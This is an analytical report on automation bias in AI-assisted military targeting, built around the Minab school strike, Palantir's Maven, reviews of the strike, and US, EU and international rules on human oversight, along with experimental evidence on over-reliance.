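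Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic, also worked within Maven during the war. The Decoder cites earlier reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article for the news site Semafor, reports that Claude quickly scans and summarises documents. These accounts may partly describe the same work, because a point of interest can become a target once an officer accepts it. None of them connects Claude to the Minab record.

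### The missing civilian-harm review

After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon built up a staff to reduce civilian harm. Its members mapped the civilians around a target, estimated how many people would be present and suggested less dangerous ways to strike. About 200 people worked on this, according to ProPublica reporting summarised by Straight Arrow News. Hegseth then cut the number by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a handful of the posts.

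No one on that staff reviewed the Minab site. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that this was because of the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Either might have been enough to prevent a review, since one person could not have examined 1,000 targets and even a full team could not have examined targets that planners did not send to it. Such reviews had become routine, though they were never compulsory.

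Nobody knows whether a review would have saved the school. But someone asked to map the civilians around the base would probably have looked at a recent image of the area, and the school was visible from above. If the reviewer had used sources other than the target record, this would also have been verification in the strict sense. A reviewer examining whether the strike served the war plan would have assumed the record was correct.

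### How many people died

The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran examined the strike, which killed more than 150 people, according to a Hindustan Times report on the mission's work. Bloomberg gives the same total and counts at least 123 children among the dead. Amnesty International puts the toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, a total of at least 182.

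Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports that the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand objected in March that every figure then available came from the Iranian regime. Her objection was reasonable at the time, and the American government had not confirmed any number either. It is weaker now that the UN mission has reported. The counts of children killed still differ, but the differences do not affect the explanation of what went wrong in choosing the target. Bloomberg describes the strike as the American targeting error that has killed the most children this century, even by the lower counts.

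### An inquiry without a published report

Some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. Public evidence soon supported this. The missile fragments matched a Tomahawk, which only the United States was known to be using in the war, according to Just Security, a website on national security law. President Trump at first blamed Iran without giving evidence, then said he did not know enough and would accept the inquiry's results, Reuters (2026) reported in March. By 14 July he was telling Fox News that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

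Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, under a general from outside Central Command. According to a CNN article republished by Egypt Independent, members of Congress have said the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. The article also describes tension over the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which normally reviews strikes in depth. After an attack on Iranian nuclear sites, the DIA carried out such a review without waiting for a request. Its findings undermined Trump's claims about the attack's effectiveness, and its director later lost his job. For Minab, CNN reports, the DIA joined only an initial, more superficial review.

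In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that they planned to withhold the report at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could put off that deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished. By early December there was still no news of a release.

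Almost everything known about the inquiry therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The main accounts agree on the outdated record, the unconnected note and the hurry, so those points are fairly secure. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven is less secure because it rests on the September interviews, and the officials did not explain why staff had expected Maven to catch old intelligence.

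### Analysts, Palantir or the Pentagon

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the analysts who compile target lists over many years. They believed the analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add them to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can go through far more material than people can. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

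This account explains well how the record came to be wrong. The building became a school years before the war, and people repeatedly failed to correct the entry. The account explains less about why nobody caught the error in February 2026. Six months after Albergotti concluded that the early speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong", officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg about the reliance on Maven. Both accounts can be true, since an analyst can make an error and someone else can trust software to catch it.

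Albergotti also describes a weakness in how reviewers use automatic image comparison. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people review each target again. If they notice something odd, they can send the target to software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. The software could help most with changes that people overlook, but reviewers would send it only the targets they already doubted.

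Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract specifies.

Palantir's position is reasonable if the question is whether Maven did what the company had promised, but it does not settle whether the design, training or sales material led users to expect more. Palantir employs former senior officers, some of whom have security clearances and work at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. They were well placed to correct a misunderstanding about what Maven checked, although no evidence has emerged that they knew of one.

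In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), law professor Rebecca Crootof holds the Pentagon responsible. She accepts that AI can make targeting errors faster and more numerous, and that automation bias makes a human in the loop an unreliable safeguard, but argues that designing the whole process carefully could reduce most of these problems. Contractors have little reason to insist on this, because they want to sell their products and the law protects them from paying for defects. The Pentagon had created policies and hired about 166 people to prevent civilian harm, then abandoned the effort. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm cases in Afghanistan.

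Her use of the Vincennes as an example of automation bias is less convincing. She writes that Aegis labelled the airliner as a fighter, but the Navy's inquiry found otherwise. Her main argument does not depend on that case, and reports published after she wrote in April, about overridden warnings and the absent civilian-harm review, mostly strengthen it. They also make it more specific by distinguishing, within "the Pentagon", an analyst who noticed the school from commanders who reportedly approved targets whose records they had been warned about.

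### The UN mission's finding

In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covered Minab and a strike in Lamerd the same day that killed 22 people. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the Minab school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

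"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the mission's report is not binding. The Defense Department declined to comment on it. A senior administration official, answering Bloomberg's questions about the strike, pointed to the continuing inquiry and added: "The United States does not target civilians." The official thus denied an intention to kill civilians but did not address the mission's complaint about a failure to check.

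Automation bias could matter to a legal case because it affects what people knew. An officer who honestly believed that Maven had checked the age of the intelligence may have been careless. An officer who read a warning that the record was years old and approved the target for the sake of speed knowingly took a risk. Bloomberg's account of the staff is closer to the first case, and CNN's account of the commanders is much closer to the second.

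### How far automation bias explains it

A case of automation bias requires a wrong output, access to contrary evidence and a person who would have decided otherwise without the machine. Even the first condition is hard to apply at Minab, because the target record was certainly wrong, but people had written it and Maven passed it on. If Maven recommended striking the site on the first day, accepting that recommendation would be a commission error. If staff assumed the intelligence was current because Maven gave no warning, they made an omission error.

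What the officials told Bloomberg fits an omission error. Staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent information, and they apparently relied on it too much to check for themselves. If Maven had no function for finding such problems, the lack of a warning was no evidence that a record was correct. Staff would then have had less reason to rely on it than the *Royal Majesty*'s officers, who had seen their alarm work before.

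CNN's report complicates this, because its sources said the databases did contain alerts and commanders overrode them. The two accounts could describe different people. A senior officer might have approved the old record when it went onto the list, and staff might later have seen the target in Maven without the warning. Maven would then have resembled the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot, which could not detect its receiver's warning. This is only a possible explanation, because nobody has reported whether Maven displayed the databases' warnings.

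Contrary evidence clearly existed, but the people who handled the target did not all have the same access to it:

| Evidence against the target record | Where it was | Did it reach those choosing targets? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's remark of 2019 | An intelligence tool with no link to the target database | No |
| Warnings that the record was old | The target databases | Senior commanders reportedly overrode them |
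| Satellite images of the fence and football pitch | Commercial archives, and probably the military's own | Unknown |
| The school's entry in business listings | The internet | Apparently not |

Someone with an internet connection could have found the school in a few minutes. The condition is therefore met for Central Command as an organisation, though it may not be met for an individual officer who had hundreds of targets to process before the war began. In that case, as with the Patriot crew in 2003, much depends on who decided how much time and information the officer had.

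The third condition is the weakest. Without Maven, the record would still have described a naval facility. Analysts had already reviewed the building several times without correcting the record, and the Pentagon made Maven central to its operations only in the year before the strike. More time with the list might have helped, but that history gives little reason to be confident. Maven may also have mattered by making it practical to prepare so many targets so quickly. With a shorter list, planners might have left out the Minab site or checked it properly, but they might equally have kept it, since the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority for Central Command.

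On present evidence, over-reliance on Maven is a plausible contributing cause, but the outdated record and the decision to go ahead without checking it are better established. A published report could change that assessment, but it would need to state what Maven displayed for this site, who recommended the site for the first day, and whether the staff who expected a warning were the ones who handled it. It would also help to know what those staff had been taught about Maven and whether anyone had asked for vetting.

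### Checks added to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for facts that would rule the target out and for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts also want software to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

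Whether such a check counts as verification depends on the evidence it uses, whether software or a person does it. Software that rereads the same target record can detect that the record is old or contradicts itself, but not that a correctly formatted, consistent entry describes a building that has since become a school. A program that compares the record with a new satellite image, a public map or the analyst's unlinked remark uses separate evidence, and could have exposed the Minab error. The public description of Palantir's functions mentions "underlying intelligence", which could mean either kind of check.

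The new functions might also lead staff to check less. If n records are wrong, the software catches a share s of them and staff catch a share h of the rest, the number that remain is

n × (1 − s) × (1 − h).

Suppose 100 records are wrong and staff working alone would catch half, leaving 50. With software that catches 80, ten errors remain if staff are as careful as before, and 20 if they stop checking the records it doesn't flag. Both results are better than having no software. But if the software catches only 30 and staff stop checking the rest, 70 errors remain, which is worse. The staff who thought Maven already looked for outdated intelligence may have been relying on a check that caught no errors.

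The functions have caught "some anomalies", but nobody has said how many they missed, so s cannot be calculated from this. Palantir or the Pentagon could estimate s by running the functions on old target lists with errors that people have since found, including the one at Minab. Even a high s would have helped little on 28 February if commanders could have overridden the new warnings, as they reportedly overrode the old ones.

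## 2012–2026: Rules and working methods meant to make people check

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons does not cover the Maven Smart System, because Maven recommends targets but does not fire at them. Officers who use it must still obey the law of war, which requires all feasible precautions before an attack. The rules that do mention automation bias mostly call for training or awareness, and experiments suggest that neither is enough.

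### The Pentagon's weapons directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The directive applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack targets that a person has selected. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, points out that neither version explains what an appropriate level is.

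Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden missile attacks are exempt from this approval, an exemption that seems to cover Patriot and Aegis. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic testing and displays that trained operators can readily understand.

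The 2023 text excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) did not list this exclusion, but it also covered only weapons, so the new wording probably spelled out an existing limit. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, criticise the assumption that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact. By the time an officer sees a ranked list of targets, the software has already narrowed the choice. They want the directive to require one accountable person for each engagement and a careful review of every AI-generated target at each stage. They do not say how long a careful review should take, which would largely determine how burdensome their proposal is.

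In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, or by about 3 September. There seems to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued one. Even an on-time update might have left Maven out, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mentions neither decision-support systems nor automation bias. It does order a training curriculum on what AI can and cannot do.

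The military's unpublished targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, deals with such software more directly. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article, the doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It also foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. Bainbridge thought in 1983 that people were poorly suited to this kind of monitoring. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

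The Pentagon also has non-binding guidelines for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which Congress's auditors questioned officials building ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

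### International commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration covers decision-support software as well as weapons. It is not legally binding, but endorsing states agree to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) criticises such initiatives for abstract language about "responsibility", which could obscure duties that states already have under international law.

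There is some evidence that training people about automation bias helps. In Skitka's experiment with pairs of students, it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. An officer with similar training might question more of the recommended targets and still fail to notice a school because the software gave no warning.

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Draft texts from the talks have listed reducing automation bias among operators as one of the measures states should take. But the negotiators work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

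In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack it at once, while a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on its mistake. Automation bias can reduce that person to a "passive approver". Blanchard and Bruun consider it defensible for states to add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks or do neither.

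In its briefing for the informal exchanges on military AI that UN members held in June 2026, Human Rights Watch called for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. It argued that a military whose own use of AI leaves too little time for checking cannot cite the lack of time as an excuse. The argument is weaker for a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile than for the attack on Minab, because the Minab attackers chose when to start the war and how many targets to hit on the first day.

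### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, addresses automation bias. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system.

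Awareness is a modest goal, since the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator could state the correct rule afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the act puts this duty mainly on the system's maker, although working conditions at the organisation using the system can cause automation bias too. For example, a bank's software supplier cannot decide how many loan files each clerk has to review.

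Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. These rules do not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could use a system like Lavender without following them.

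These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Congress and nuclear weapons

American lawmakers have tried to regulate military AI through the annual defence bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

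The House narrowly passed its version of the bill that month, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*. Negotiators were still working on a final text in late November, as Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports. If they fail to finish this year, the matter passes to the Democrats, who take over the defence committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Even if Kelly's provision becomes law, an officer with full authority over a strike could still approve whatever the software recommends.

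Commitments on nuclear weapons have the same weakness. The United States, Britain and France have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use them, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in November 2024. But if President Carter had ordered retaliation during one of the false missile alarms, the decision would have been based on false data even though a human was in full control of it.

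Biden's guidance for national security agencies went further, barring them from using AI to remove people from actions critical to "informing" the president's nuclear decisions as well as executing them. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI "and associated guidance", which appears to include that ban. The published text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though its classified annex might. A defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 still states that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

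### Accountability and experience of failure

In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had about 180 students fly simulated missions with an imperfect automated aid, and told some of them that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they had to answer for their speed. An army that holds reviewers responsible for the number of targets they process may therefore see no reduction in errors.

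The result may not carry over to professionals. In the false-fire study, telling airline pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. The pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

Trainers can also let people see the aid fail. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with a program that diagnosed faults. During training, half saw the program make wrong diagnoses, while the others only heard that it could. Those who saw the failures later checked more of the evidence behind each diagnosis, but still not all of it. The study was too small to establish whether they would also follow fewer wrong diagnoses.

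### Deciding before seeing the answer

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) asked 199 people online to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some people had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Together, these three designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. They did not eliminate over-reliance, and people tended to dislike the designs that reduced it most. Because the main comparison combined all three designs, it is weaker evidence for making people decide first than for slowing them down in general.

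Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of deciding before seeing the AI's advice in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. The researchers were surprised to find that the extra step did not lengthen the task.

In Guo and colleagues' terms, deciding before seeing the AI's advice seems to have lowered the radiologists' reliance on it without improving their discrimination between good and bad advice. That trade-off may be acceptable in planned strikes, but probably not in air defence. The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment always decided first, so the experiment can't show how much this contributed to their low error rate.

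### Explanations and second reviewers

An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Maia Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose a drug. The clinicians' choices were less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a brief, easily understood explanation than when they received no recommendation.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found the opposite effect in experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with an AI's help. A highlighted path made little difference on easy mazes but reduced over-reliance on hard ones, because tracing the path was much quicker than solving the maze. Explanations probably help most when they make an answer quicker to check. For a suspected barracks, a dated photograph would therefore be more useful than a sentence about "patterns consistent with military activity".

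Adding a second reviewer does not always reduce errors. Skitka's pairs made as many as people working alone. Dietlind Cymek (2018) found a likely reason in a simulated control room with 36 participants. Those who shared the checking of an automated system with a partner checked it less and noticed fewer of its failures. In 2023 she and her colleagues had 42 people look for defects on circuit boards. People working alone found about 4.2 of five critical defects, while those who knew that a robot had already inspected the boards found about 3.3.

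If each of two reviewers catches a share r of the errors independently, together they catch

1 − (1 − r)².

Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would catch 96% together. But if each is less careful because the other is also checking, and catches only 55%, the pair catches about 80%, no more than one careful reviewer alone. The second reviewer should therefore judge the file without knowing what the first decided.

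### Reviewing one flagged target

Suppose software flags a walled building as a barracks. A review that combines these methods might go as follows, with assumed times for an analyst who has the necessary images and records at hand:

| Step | What the analyst does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | Looks at a recent image without the software's label and writes down what the building seems to be | 8 |
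| Independent source | Looks for the building in a source the software did not use, such as a public map, a business listing or a separate intelligence report | 15 |
| Age of the data | Finds the date of the latest evidence that the building has a military use | 2 |
| Named reason | Signs the approval and states the evidence for it, or rejects the target | 5 |

First, the analyst notices markings on the ground and writes "possibly a school". The software then shows a different label, which gives the analyst a reason to look harder. A business listing for a school at the same address would be enough to stop approval. If the analyst finds no listing, the building could still be a school, so the file needs more evidence.

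The date in the third step must be the date of the evidence for military use, because a new photograph attached to a ten-year-old description can make the whole file look recent. If that evidence is older than a set limit, the system should block approval until someone renews the evidence, as a hard block stops an oversized trade. The reason in the fourth step must cite evidence other than the software's label, since "listed as a barracks" would only repeat the claim under review.

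The organisation also has to measure whether the procedure works. Airports do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. A targeting unit could plant files with known errors, such as a clinic described as a barracks, and count how many its analysts reject. It would have to keep these files out of any system that could pass them to a weapon. It should also include some files on targets known to be valid, and count how many the analysts wrongly reject.

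Planted files may improve performance as well as measure it. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 30% of the target objects when 1% of the images contained one, but only 7% when half did.

With one planted error for every ten real targets, and six hours of actual checking per analyst per day, the staff needed would be:

| | 50 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
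|---|---|---|
| Files, including planted errors | 55 | 1,100 |
| Time at 30 minutes a file | 27.5 hours | 550 hours |
| Analysts needed | 5 | 92 |
| Analysts needed with an independent second review | 10 | 184 |
| Days to test staff on 100 planted errors | 20 | 1 |

Five analysts facing the longer list would have about 1.6 minutes for each file, too little for even one of the two main checks. On these assumptions, a military that wanted 1,000 targets a day could check them only by assigning many more people to the work. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

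Fewer analysts would be needed if all 1,100 files got a five-minute check and only one in five got the remaining 25 minutes. This would take about 183 hours a day, or 31 analysts. It would work only if the short check picked out the right files for closer review, which could also be tested with planted errors.

If staff reject 80 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch between 71% and 87% of real errors, provided that the planted ones are as hard to spot. Suppose 5% of targets are wrong and staff catch 80% of the errors. They would approve one wrong target every two days if they reviewed 50 targets a day, and ten a day if they reviewed 1,000. To approve only one wrong target every two days while reviewing 1,000 a day, they would have to catch 99% of the errors.

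### Who takes the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. Worse, in his view, promising human review makes a faulty or controversial tool seem acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without fixing it. Lavender may be an example, because even a cursory review let the army say that a person had approved each target.

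Madeleine Clare Elish makes a related argument about blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest operator of an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, protecting the system and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened. The Uber crash in Tempe fits this description fairly well. Uber had designed the job of the employee behind the wheel, but prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The employee, who had been inattentive and deserved some of the blame, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

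The main reply is that removing the approver would also remove the last chance to stop a mistake. Petrov and the American officers who dismissed the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980 are good evidence for this. The Citigroup trader who made the original error also cancelled the orders. But a reviewer with neither Petrov's knowledge nor the American officers' independent evidence provides much weaker protection.

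Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the task and that people can oversee it effectively, and then to submit that evidence for public approval. His proposal does not require them to remove the human approver. Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors would provide such evidence, although a military would probably keep the results secret. If reviewers caught almost none of the errors, keeping the reviewers would prevent few mistakes, and the organisation would have to add staff, shorten the target list or give up the tool.

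Elish's argument also applies to signed approvals. If only the analyst signs, the analyst could take the blame for a workload that someone else imposed. The commander who sets the number of targets and the time for checking them should sign for those decisions too.
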